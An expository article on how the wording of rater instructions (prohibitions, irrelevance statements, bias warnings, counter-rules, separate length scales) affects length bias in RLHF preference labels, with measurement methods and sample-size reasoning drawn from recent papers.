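# How the wording of rater instructions changes bias in human preference data

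## Preference labels, rater instructions and length bias

A preference label is a recorded judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better than the other. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect tens of thousands of these labels and train their models on them, because nobody can write a formula for most of what people want from a chatbot, such as a story that holds their interest. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some of the feedback now comes from other language models.

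The people or models that label preference data work from written instructions. These often include a line about features that should not affect the judgement, such as the length of a response. Few researchers have directly tested how well such a line works or how much its exact wording matters.

### One label from start to finish

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that the chipmaker NVIDIA released. Each comparison begins with a prompt that a real user typed to a chatbot. Two different language models, from a pool of 17, each write a response. A human rater (or annotator) reads the conversation and both responses with the instructions available, then chooses whether Response 1 or Response 2 is slightly better, better or much better, which gives six possible verdicts. A seventh option covers pairs in which neither response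 is valid. The rater also writes a justification of 10 to 50 words. Raters may search the web to check facts but may not ask a chatbot.

Three to five people judge each pair independently. Wang and colleagues average the three verdicts that agree most, but discard the pair if even those three are far apart. Pairs that average to a tie stay in the published data but are not used in training.

The remaining pairs go to a reward model, which learns from preference labels to give any response a score. The standard recipe, which Lambert sets out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

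P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a chance of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance. Training infers the scores from the raters' choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the rater chose. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. Training adjusts the reward model in thousands of small steps to reduce the total penalty.

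The formula does not include raters' reasons for their choices, even when they write them down. If one rater chooses response A because it is correct and another chooses it because it looks thorough, their labels are identical.

In the last step, the language model being trained writes several responses to each prompt (four in Wang and colleagues' runs). The reward model scores them in place of a human rater, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Any bias the reward model learned from the labels can therefore pass to the language model, and may become stronger.

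### The raters and their instruction pages

More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on the NVIDIA dataset through the contracting firms Scale AI and Translated. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, and programming questions went to people who had worked as software engineers. Other projects use crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks through a website. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes engaging workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Ordinary users also supply labels when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which they prefer.

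Developers also use model raters, which are language models prompted to give the same kind of judgement. Papers call them LLM judges or autoraters. They cost far less than people, and the labels in two well-known datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, came from OpenAI's GPT-4. Wang and colleagues object that such labels can be no better than GPT-4's own judgement, and that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the same book, that how frontier companies now mix human and model labels is not public.

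Developers who buy human labels agree on the instructions with the vendor before work starts, and these are often long and full of corner cases. Wang and colleagues' instructions begin with the tasks to skip, such as those that contain private data or ask for medical advice. They define five scales, from correctness to verbosity, rank them by priority, and explain how large a difference must be before "slightly better" becomes "better". They state that verbosity "should have no direct impact on preference ranking" in most cases, because a good response can be short or long. Irrelevant padding counts against clarity, and missing information counts against correctness. But if two responses tie on everything else, the rater should slightly prefer the shorter one.

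So raters are told to ignore length but also to use it as a tiebreaker. They were certainly aware of length, since 31.2% of their justifications contained a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "thorough". That count doesn't show that length influenced their choices, because "detailed" may be praise for content.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), annotators compared pairs of long research reports written by AI, with a suggested 10 to 15 minutes per pair. They had to read both reports in full before comparing them, and had to choose one. Their instructions included a list headed "Biases to Avoid", which reminded them that longer reports are not automatically better. The designers dealt with some of the listed biases directly, by shuffling which report appeared on which side and removing the model names. Length cannot be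 hidden in an ordinary comparison, because a rater who reads both responses can see which is longer, so reducing length bias depends more on the instructions.

### Length bias and its relatives

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg so that the yolk is firm. One answer says, "Boil it for ten minutes, then put it in cold water to stop the cooking." The other says, "To get an egg with a firm yolk, you will want to boil the egg for a total of ten minutes. Once the ten minutes are over, the next step is to take the egg and put it in cold water, because the cold water will stop the egg from cooking any further." The second answer gives the same advice but is more than three times as long. A rater who keeps choosing the longer answer across many such pairs shows length bias, also called verbosity bias, which is a preference for longer responses beyond what their quality justifies. Raters can also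 be biased towards shorter responses.

It is hard to tell whether raters favor longer answers beyond what their quality justifies, because longer answers often contain more and deserve to win. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from quality using GPT-4 as the rater. GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones. But when they pasted three copies of an answer together, which tripled its length without adding information, it won less than half the time against the ordinary answers. They conclude that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. However, word-for-word repetition is an extreme and obvious fault, so GPT-4 could penalize it and still favor milder padding.

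*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports a more worrying pattern in answers to clinical questions. The preferred answers were systematically longer than the rejected ones but tended to score lower on clinical safety, so length was not a reliable sign of safer advice. The difference in length doesn't prove that raters preferred those answers because they were longer. Showing that would require measuring the effect of length itself.

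*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests model raters for four other biases that recur alongside length bias. Formatting bias is a preference for headings, labelled steps or typeset equations regardless of content. Confidence bias is a preference for assertive phrasing over hedged phrasing. Authority bias is a preference for answers that cite studies, institutions or experts, even invented ones. Position bias is a preference for a response because of its place on the page, typically the first. A fifth bias in raters, sycophancy, is a preference for responses that flatter the user or agree with the user's stated beliefs at the expense of truth. Lambert considers verbosity and formatting habits easier to detect and correct during training than sycophancy, which developers often wouldn't think to cover in the labelling criteria.

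### Why the wording might matter

A label is an answer to a question, and answers depend on how the question is asked. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) draws on decades of survey research in which the wording and order of questions changed people's answers, more for opinions than for facts. Similarly, when people labelled texts as hate speech or offensive language, splitting the task over two screens and changing the order of the two questions both affected the results. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) extends the comparison to language models, on the grounds that prompting a model to label text closely resembles giving someone a survey.

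The NVIDIA data may show this too. Labels from Scale AI's raters cluster around "better", while those from Translated's raters cluster near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two firms may have trained their raters, openly or not, to express preferences with different strength. They also note that Translated's prompts may have been easier, which would make the responses closer in quality.

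Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take this argument furthest in their position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF assumes that a rater has a preference and that the task captures it. They doubt both assumptions, at least for questions of value. Psychologists have found that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. For example, people make different choices when the same treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". If raters form their judgements this way, the instructions help shape those judgements, and even a sentence saying that length doesn't matter makes length more salient.

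Ghafouri and colleagues drew their evidence from two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, one person saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" answered with a stock greeting, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 crowdworkers rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of those prompts made the same request in different words. One person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases and by no more than 15 points in 70.8%.

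Ghafouri and colleagues gave each rater an inconsistency score, based on how widely the person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy, and split the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that when panels of five raters vote on whether a prompt is harmful, removing the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

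Both numbers look somewhat inflated. The appendix lists 17 prompts that flip when only the consistent half votes and 11 that flip when only the inconsistent half does. The published figure combines both counts, while 17 out of 150 is 11.3%. The 13.2 points are the gap between the halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The inconsistency score can also count against careful raters, because Li and colleagues built their prompts to run from benign to plainly harmful. A rater who correctly scores a mild prompt and a severe one on the same theme far apart can look inconsistent.

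Flipping one verdict in nine would still matter to anyone training a model on those verdicts. But the study is only indirect evidence about instructions. Its raters scored single prompts for harm instead of choosing between two responses, and the wording varied in the prompts, not the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. If so, the wording of an instruction could change verdicts most on close pairs like the two egg answers, where a rater has little besides length to go on.

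To keep length out of those close calls, the designer of an instruction page could use a prohibition, such as "Do not let length affect your judgement." A rater can try to obey it while still believing that longer answers are better, but has to notice the influence of length to resist it. The designer could instead use an irrelevance statement, such as "Length carries no information about quality." This is a claim that raters may believe or doubt, and it does not require them to resist anything. Does it matter which wording designers use, and is the answer the same for people and for models?

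## Measuring a length bias and the effect of an instruction on it

To learn which wording works better, a researcher has to measure length bias under each one. Counting how often raters prefer the longer response isn't enough, because the longer response is often better.

### When the longer answer is also the better one

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to assess legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted for 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnity clause. To vary the quality, they told the model to be excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including completeness and depth of analysis. Covering more points in more depth requires more words, so the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers chose the better document in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons.

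That figure alone can't show what the lawyers were responding to. They didn't always pick the longer document, or they would have chosen the better one almost every time. The better document also won about as often in the quarter of pairs closest in length (64.0%) as in the quarter furthest apart (65.7%). But raters who sometimes guessed and otherwise picked the longer document would produce the same pattern.

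So Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent document by about the original difference in length. For example, if the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 600, the new target was 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 judgements on reversed versions of pairs they had already judged. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% with the original pairs.

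A simple model splits the original advantage into two parts, L and Q. L is the number of percentage points that length adds to the excellent document's win rate when that document is longer, and subtracts when it is shorter. Q is the number of points that everything else adds.

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length is therefore associated with 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. With only 12 lawyers, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

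Yang and colleagues describe this share as associated with length and decline to call it a bias. A good lawyer covers edge cases and competing readings, which takes space. The new version of the weaker document had hundreds of extra words for this and may have been better work than the old one. The lawyers' preferences changed with length, but that change may have been justified.

### Why comparisons alone cannot separate length from quality

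The natural remedy is to estimate the effect of length from the data and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that pairwise comparisons alone can't support this. They added a weight for length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of choosing A = (q(A) − q(B)) + c × (x(A) − x(B)) + k

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. A response's quality is q, and x is its length or, in most of the tests, whether it contains elaboration. The weight the rater gives to x is c, and k is any bias towards the response that comes first.

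Suppose an elaborate response has a quality of 2 and the rater adds one point for elaboration, for a total of 3. A rater who ignores elaboration would also give a total of 3 if the response's quality were 3. Adding one point to the quality of every elaborate response and subtracting one point from c therefore leaves every predicted verdict the same. More data don't help. Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, and the data still contained no information about how to divide the total between quality and the points added for elaboration.

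Any correction therefore depends on an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. Xu and colleagues made that true by adding empty elaboration to answers at random, and the correction then helped five biased model raters identify 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers. It failed on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries in which people gave longer summaries higher scores. There the correction removed real differences in quality from the scores, and the model rater identified 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%.

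LLMBar is a test set in which many of the worse responses look attractive. In one group of its pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer response 40% of the time, although the longer response was better only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised the model's agreement with human verdicts from 58% to 86%. However, Xu and colleagues fitted this correction to those same verdicts, which contained evidence that length was misleading. They did not fit the SummEval correction to human verdicts, so the two results differ in method as well as in data. A simulation supports the general pattern. The correction helped less as the correlation between quality and length rose, and it began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

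A researcher can avoid this problem by collecting some trusted labels and correcting for length only if that improves agreement with them. With ten or more such labels, the rule that Xu and colleagues tested never applied the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. A researcher who controls the responses can do better by writing the same content in a terse version and an elaborate one. Because q is the same for both, it cancels in the comparison, and the researcher can measure c directly from the verdicts after allowing for position. GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate version every time in pairs with equal content. It marked down obvious filler, much as GPT-4 marked down the tripled answers in Hu and colleagues' test.

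### Who decides whether length should count

Writing each response twice, with and without elaboration, shows how much raters care about elaboration, but calling that preference a bias requires deciding that elaboration should count for nothing. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) argue in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that a fair rater should take verbosity into account, unlike race and gender, which should have no influence on a decision. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) present a method for removing the influence of length on reward models, but they doubt that zero correlation between length and reward is the right target, since users sometimes ask for detail. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website that collects people's preferences between chatbots, and concedes that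 the influence of style there is hard to separate from genuine preference.

Some of the preference for longer responses may come from the task. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people who read responses with people who heard them, and found that the listeners were less sensitive to length. The readers weren't necessarily wrong, because a long answer is easy to skim but tedious to listen to.

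Whether a preference for length is a mistake depends on what the raters are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension.** Raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. The designers can overrule them freely.
- **Evidence.** Raters supply independent evidence, either about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what a community believes or prefers.
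- **Authority.** Raters have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the wider population and the designers have agreed to be bound by them.

Coyne doesn't discuss length, but the distinction matters for an instruction such as "Do not let length affect your judgement." Suppose a rater picks the longer of the two answers about boiling an egg. If the designers think length should count for nothing and the rater's job is to extend their judgement, the choice is an error and the instruction corrects it. If the rater is giving evidence about which answer is more accurate, the choice is still an error, because both answers give the same advice. But in that case the instruction could do harm on other pairs, where length is a fair clue to completeness for a rater who can't check every detail.

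If the developer wants evidence about what users like, a rater who prefers the longer answer and says so is reporting correctly, and the instruction not to favor longer answers makes the evidence less accurate. If raters have authority over the chatbot's style, the instruction overrides a decision that was theirs to make.

Real instruction pages tend to fit one model or the other. NVIDIA's ranked scales and tiebreaking rule fit the extension model. By contrast, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study of personalised responses in which participants selected the answer they would prefer to receive. The instructions were worded to avoid suggesting that more personalisation was better. Telling participants not to consider length would fit poorly with asking which answer they would prefer.

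Coyne recommends splitting the task into dimensions and choosing a role for each. For length, that could mean asking experts which response is more accurate and asking ordinary users how much detail they want. The role also affects how to check the labels. Agreement between raters is a good sign if the question has a right answer, but if the aim is to record varied tastes, an instruction that makes everyone agree about length may have removed the differences the labels were meant to record.

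### Measures of length bias

The usual measures assume that somebody has settled this question, and that length should count for nothing once quality is equal. The simplest one uses pairs of equal quality:

b = P(rater chooses the longer response) − P(rater chooses the shorter response)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no overall preference for longer or shorter responses, and a negative score means a preference for shorter ones. Ties count for neither side, so a rater who picks the longer response 40% of the time, the shorter 20% and neither 40% scores 0.20.

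*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calculated b for five model raters, all since superseded. The raters compared 50 answers with versions that a model had expanded to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, a net difference of only six pairs. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a copy of the longer one with more than half cut off. All five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for shorter answers did not hold when the extra length carried content.

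Pairs of equal quality are hard to find. Padding can make an answer worse, so a fair rater might score a little below zero on Soumik's expanded answers. *AudioJudge* (2025) uses pairs already rated as ties and checks which response a model prefers when one is at least five tokens (words or parts of words) longer. But if the people who rated them as ties were biased towards length, the longer response in a tied pair is probably slightly worse.

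When the responses differ in quality, a researcher can measure length bias with the accuracy gap, which is the rater's accuracy on pairs whose better response is longer minus its accuracy on pairs whose better response is shorter. A rater that always picked the longer response would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. Saito and colleagues formulated a version of this measure and found a gap of 33 percentage points for GPT-4 and 43 for GPT-3.5.

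The gap can change substantially while overall accuracy stays almost the same. Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model that was right on 80.7% of test pairs when the better response was longer and on 56.9% when it was shorter. After they trained it to disregard length, the figures were 73.6% and 65.7%. The gap shrank from 24 points to 8, while overall accuracy went from 70.1% to 69.8%. The gap can also be negative, as it would be after overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a reward model that was right on 81.2% of pairs when the correct answer was concise and on 56.2% when it was verbose.

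The measured gap depends on who decides which response is better. Saito and colleagues used people's choices as the standard, but those people also tended to prefer longer answers, so the gap shows how far GPT-4 departed from human choices rather than from quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of subtraction for models that judge answers about images. It treats the human annotators as unbiased, so their gap is zero by definition. An experiment on human raters therefore needs a different standard, such as facts that anyone can check or the clinical safety criteria in *Preferred, Not Safer*.

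A small gap can also be misleading. Saito and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't account for how much longer one response is, so opposite errors on slightly longer and much longer responses could cancel out. Zou and colleagues found that models often preferred an answer with more explanation and detail even when it contradicted the image. GPT-4o was 59 points less accurate when the more informative answer was the wrong one, and making the answers almost equal in length only reduced the difference to about 45 points. An instruction could likewise stop raters from rewarding length while they still reward responses that look substantive.

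A logistic model can handle pairs that differ in both quality and length. It is the formula from Xu and colleagues with an outside measure of quality and extra terms for the instruction:

log-odds of choosing A = (βQ + γQ × I) × ΔQ + (βL + γL × I) × ΔL + k

ΔQ is A's quality minus B's, and ΔL is A's length minus B's. I is 1 for raters who received the instruction and 0 for the others. βQ and βL are the weights raters give to quality and length without the instruction, and γQ and γL are the changes in those weights that the instruction causes. A useful instruction makes γL negative. If βL + γL falls below zero, the raters have overcorrected.

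The data must include enough pairs in which the shorter response is better. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) makes a similar point about AlpacaEval, a chatbot ranking that estimates how each chatbot would score if its answers were as long as a reference model's. The estimate can go wrong unless each chatbot has produced both long and short answers, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* would be nearly useless for measuring length bias, because the shorter document was better in only about 11 of 1,530.

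The proof by Xu and colleagues is a bigger obstacle to a correction formula than to an experiment on instructions. Part of what looks like a weight on length may be a weight on unmeasured quality. But if the researcher randomly chooses which raters get the instruction, and the instruction doesn't change the weight they put on quality, that part is the same in both groups and cancels when the researcher subtracts one group's weight on length from the other's. The experiment can then measure how far the instruction moves the weight on length. It can't show whether the raters ended up neutral or went too far, because that depends on how much of the original weight reflected quality.

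### Less biased or just less careful

An instruction can lower b by confusing raters. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 70% of the time, and the clearly better of two equally long responses 90% of the time. These are log-odds of 0.85 and 2.20. If a muddled page of instructions halves both log-odds, the longer response wins 60% of the time and the better one 75%. Length still matters just as much relative to quality, and the labels are worse, but a study that reported only b would show an improvement, from 0.40 to 0.21. A good instruction would lower the 70% to 60% and leave the 90% unchanged.

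The bias would also remain after training. Halving the weights on length and quality halves every difference between scores in the Bradley-Terry formula but doesn't change which response scores higher, so a reward model trained on enough of these noisier labels would rank responses in the same order as before. A study therefore has to report the weight on quality alongside the weight on length.

Sociologists encounter this problem when they compare groups of people. Allison, in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, warned that such comparisons can mislead when one group's answers contain more unexplained variation than the other's. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, extended the warning to comparisons across samples and points in time. *On group comparisons with logistic regression models* argues that these worries are usually misplaced, and that one form of them matters only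 to researchers interested in an unobserved quantity behind the answers rather than in the answers themselves.

Someone auditing a preference dataset wants to know how many labels favour the longer response, so a fall from 70% to 60% matters to them whatever caused it. But that fall alone doesn't show whether an instruction made raters care less about length, which is what someone choosing an instruction wants to know.

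Human labels contain a lot of noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance. *Same Words, Different Judgments* estimates that even moderate reliability requires three or four raters per item.

### How many judgements it takes to tell two wordings apart

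The following figures are invented. Three groups of raters compare responses of equal quality and may not declare a tie.

| Instruction | Chose the longer response | b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.40 |
| Prohibition | 58% | 0.16 |
| Irrelevance statement | 62% | 0.24 |

Both wordings reduce the bias, and the prohibition reduces it more. But the two wordings differ by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance. The standard formula for the number of independent judgements needed in each group is:

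n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%. With p1 = 0.58 and p2 = 0.62, the formula gives about 2,350 judgements per group. Distinguishing 70% from 58% takes only about 250 per group, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

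Judgements aren't independent, since each rater gives many of them and some raters like long answers more than others. If each rater judges 50 pairs, and two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the researcher must multiply the sample size needed for independent judgements by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. That makes about 8,100 judgements per group, or just over 160 raters. About 17 raters per group would be enough to show that the prohibition works better than no instruction. But if a study of that size found no difference between the two wordings, that would be almost no evidence that they have the same effect.

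Using the same pairs under each condition makes it possible to detect smaller changes. Soumik estimates that 400 pairs were enough to detect a change of four to five points in how often a model rater agreed with human verdicts, because each model judged the same pairs every time. With two separate sets of 400 independent judgements, the smallest detectable change would be about nine points.

### An experiment that could answer the question

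The ideal experiment would use four versions of one instruction page: one with a prohibition, one with an irrelevance statement, one with both and one with neither. The version with both would show whether the two sentences reinforce each other or one makes the other redundant. A neutral sentence of similar length should replace each missing one, so that the versions differ only in what raters read about length. The prohibition and the irrelevance statement should each be tested in several phrasings, because the result might otherwise be specific to one phrasing.

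Some pairs should present the same content tersely and at length, to isolate the weight raters put on length. In others, one response should contain an error that anyone can check, and the better response should be longer in half of these pairs and shorter in the other half. Researchers could use this second set to measure the accuracy gap and the weight on quality, and to detect an instruction that only made raters careless. The order of the two responses should be random. The study should also use many different pairs, because thousands of judgements on a few dozen pairs mostly measure how people feel about those particular pairs.

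People and models should judge the same pairs, because otherwise a difference between them might come from the material. Each person should see only one of the four instruction pages, since a person can't forget a prohibition after reading it. Everyone could first judge some pairs under instructions that don't mention length, so that the researcher can subtract each person's existing preference for long or short answers. A model can judge every pair under all four pages, because each request can start with no memory of the last. The experiment needs several models, because even ten thousand verdicts from one model would show only how that model judges.

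Testing whether the two sentences reinforce each other takes the most judgements. In the invented example, the prohibition lowers the 70% by 12 points and the irrelevance statement lowers it by 8, so a page with both would lower it to 50% if the effects added up. If the page with both lowers it only to 54%, detecting the difference would take about 4,600 independent judgements in each of the four groups, or about 15,900 per group if each rater makes 50 judgements with the same correlation as before. The four groups would then need nearly 1,300 raters in total, about a fifth of the number who worked on NVIDIA's dataset.

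## The wordings in use: bans, statements of irrelevance, warnings and criteria

Published rater instructions often mix several kinds of sentence about length, and some never mention it. Few rely on only a prohibition or only a statement that length is irrelevant. Each kind of sentence gives the rater a different task, so each can fail for a different reason.

### Positive criteria and the rater's own preference

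A positive criterion tells the rater what to judge, without mentioning the unwanted feature. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reproduced instructions that told raters to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpfulness included writing in clear language and answering the question the user meant to ask. Raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A long answer with useful extra steps and one false claim could therefore win during labelling but lose in the final evaluation.

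A rater who follows such criteria doesn't have to resist the influence of length. If the instruction reduces length bias, it does so by keeping the rater's attention on something else. It should therefore help most when the criterion is enough to decide between the answers, as when one is short and true and the other is long and false. It should help little with the two answers about boiling an egg, because they are equally true.

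Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, left more to the rater. They asked crowdworkers to consider whether each response was helpful, natural and accurate, then decide "based on your judgment and based on your own preference". Their guideline doesn't mention length. The raters chose the longer response 62% of the time, which under this wording may reflect taste, quality or both. Dubois and colleagues had hired the 16 people who agreed most with the researchers' own verdicts on 25 test pairs, so the raters' tastes were not a random sample. The researchers later dropped one rater whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time.

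The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also chose by their own preference, after reading that the responses differed in how they used memory. In a statistical model of 291 clear choices, differences in headings and length were the strongest predictors, ahead of every measure of memory use. The instructions didn't mention headings or length.

### Prohibitions

The standard example of a ban on considering length comes from a prompt for models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used GPT-4 to compare chatbots' answers to a set of test questions called MT-Bench, with a prompt that included the sentence "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) reused that sentence word for word.

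The MT-Bench prompt also lists depth and level of detail as criteria, and both take more words. A judge could therefore obey the ban and still choose the longer answer most of the time, and its verdicts alone wouldn't show whether it had obeyed. The version for maths questions keeps the ban but lists only correctness and helpfulness as criteria, so a judge that obeys it has less reason to choose the longer answer. The version for scoring a single answer includes depth and level of detail but has no ban.

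Bans also differ in how much they forbid. The MT-Bench sentence forbids any influence of length, including the fair inference that a one-line answer to a complicated question has probably left something out. The NVIDIA instructions from Wang and colleagues forbid only a direct influence, so raters can still mark answers down for padding and omissions.

A ban may also miss a closely related feature. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two model raters compared simulated interviews under the instruction "Do not consider conversation length as a factor". They slightly preferred shorter interviews but more strongly preferred interviews with longer turns. The paper calls the ban effective but reports no comparison without it, so the results don't show what the ban changed.

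Raters can suppress an influence only if they notice it. Someone who picks the longer of two answers because it seems clearer will agree with a ban on favoring length and still pick that answer. A ban should therefore work best when the difference in length is obvious and raters have time to reconsider.

### Irrelevance statements

It is easier to say truthfully that a response's position is irrelevant to its quality than that its length is. Yin and colleagues wrote separate instructions for each bias they tested. Those for position bias include the sentence "The position of outputs is arbitrary and carries NO information about quality." A designer can make this true by shuffling the responses. Shuffling does not make length uninformative, and the instructions for verbosity bias make a weaker claim, that a longer answer is "NOT necessarily more correct".

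A rater can accept the weaker claim, that a longer answer isn't necessarily better, and still favor longer answers. If the longer of two answers is better 70% of the time, choosing it will usually be right.

The stronger claim, that length carries no information about quality, can be false. In JudgmentBench, the better legal document was almost always the longer one. A lawyer given this claim could have seen that it was wrong after comparing a few pairs, and might then have trusted the rest of the instructions less.

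A statement that length is irrelevant should fail if raters disbelieve it. Researchers could check whether raters believe it by asking them at the end how often they think the longer response was better. If raters believe the statement, it could reduce bias even in those who never notice that length sways them, but only if their bias comes from a belief about length. A rater who likes reading long responses might accept that length is irrelevant and still choose the longer one.

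### Bias warnings

A bias warning names a tendency and tells the rater to watch for it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* lists seven "Biases to Avoid", including a preference for reports with more citations. Instead of counting citations, annotators are told to check whether each one is relevant and supports the claim beside it. Yin and colleagues' instructions on position bias tell a judge to reconsider if it is leaning towards the first output "by default".

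Raters need a chance to monitor themselves. The annotators who compared research reports had to reread both reports side by side before choosing, then write down their main reason. The researchers flagged any pair that took less than three minutes. Yin and colleagues' model judges had to name the better output and write nothing else, so any self-monitoring had to happen in whatever reasoning the model did before it answered.

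A warning usually gives the direction of a bias but not its size. Raters who learn that people tend to favour longer answers have to guess how strongly they do so themselves. If they guess too low they stay biased, and if they guess too high they overcorrect. Those who think only other people are biased will change nothing. A warning could therefore leave raters further apart, even if their average length bias falls to zero.

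### Counter-rules

A counter-rule tells the rater to penalise padding or prefer the shorter answer. The annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* had to penalise reports for padding, redundancy and material outside the question's scope.

Some designers use counter-rules to represent a particular taste. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) had a model judge responses in several roles. One was a "Concision Champion" that prefers direct answers, "penalizing unnecessary verbosity", and another was an everyday user whose vote counted four times. Dubois and colleagues had earlier built a panel of 13 simulated raters and told one to prefer long outputs and another short ones.

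Adding one word can turn a positive criterion into a counter-rule. One question in the *AlpacaFarm* guideline is whether the language is natural, with the note that "AI responses are often repetitive". The judge prompt used in *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has many of the same questions and examples, but the phrase is "often verbose or repetitive". Adding "verbose" gives a rater grounds to mark an answer down for its length alone.

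Lyu and colleagues designed this prompt to match the guideline for their human raters. Always choosing the shorter response would have matched those raters' verdicts 53.2% of the time, and always choosing the longer one 43.1%. Dubois and colleagues' raters leaned towards longer responses. This difference may not be due to the extra word, because the two projects also had different raters and responses, and only Lyu and colleagues allowed ties.

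Raters can follow a counter-rule without knowing about their own bias, but they have to be able to tell padding from content. If they can't, the rule will probably lower the ratings of long, useful answers as much as those of long, empty ones. Raters who had no length bias may start to favour short answers.

### Separate length ratings

Instructions can also ask raters to score length separately. Wang and colleagues had raters score each response from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose), relative to what the prompt calls for, before ranking the pair. If the user asked a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and explains itself is verbose. Rich detail and empty repetition can both earn a 5, so the score doesn't measure quality.

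A relative scale makes sense because the right length depends on the task. In Lyu and colleagues' data, always choosing the shorter response would have matched human verdicts 61.6% of the time on open factual questions but 43.8% on brainstorming.

Raters following the NVIDIA instructions record a response's length before they give a verdict, which in theory gives them less reason to let length affect it. Length can still affect the verdict through the helpfulness scale, which comes first in the ranking. The top helpfulness score requires a response that is "to the point without any unnecessary information".

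*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) uses a similar separation, although not for length. The study's 100 students compared AI answers with real ones from a question-and-answer platform. They chose which answer looked more human and which they would rather endorse. Both questions were on one page, with an instruction to treat them as separate judgements.

Raters may not keep such judgements apart. Scoring verbosity makes them all think about length just before they choose, including those who would otherwise have ignored it. If this effect is stronger than the benefit of recording length separately, the scale will increase length bias. A researcher could test this by having half the raters score verbosity before they choose and the other half after.

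### Five differences that often occur together

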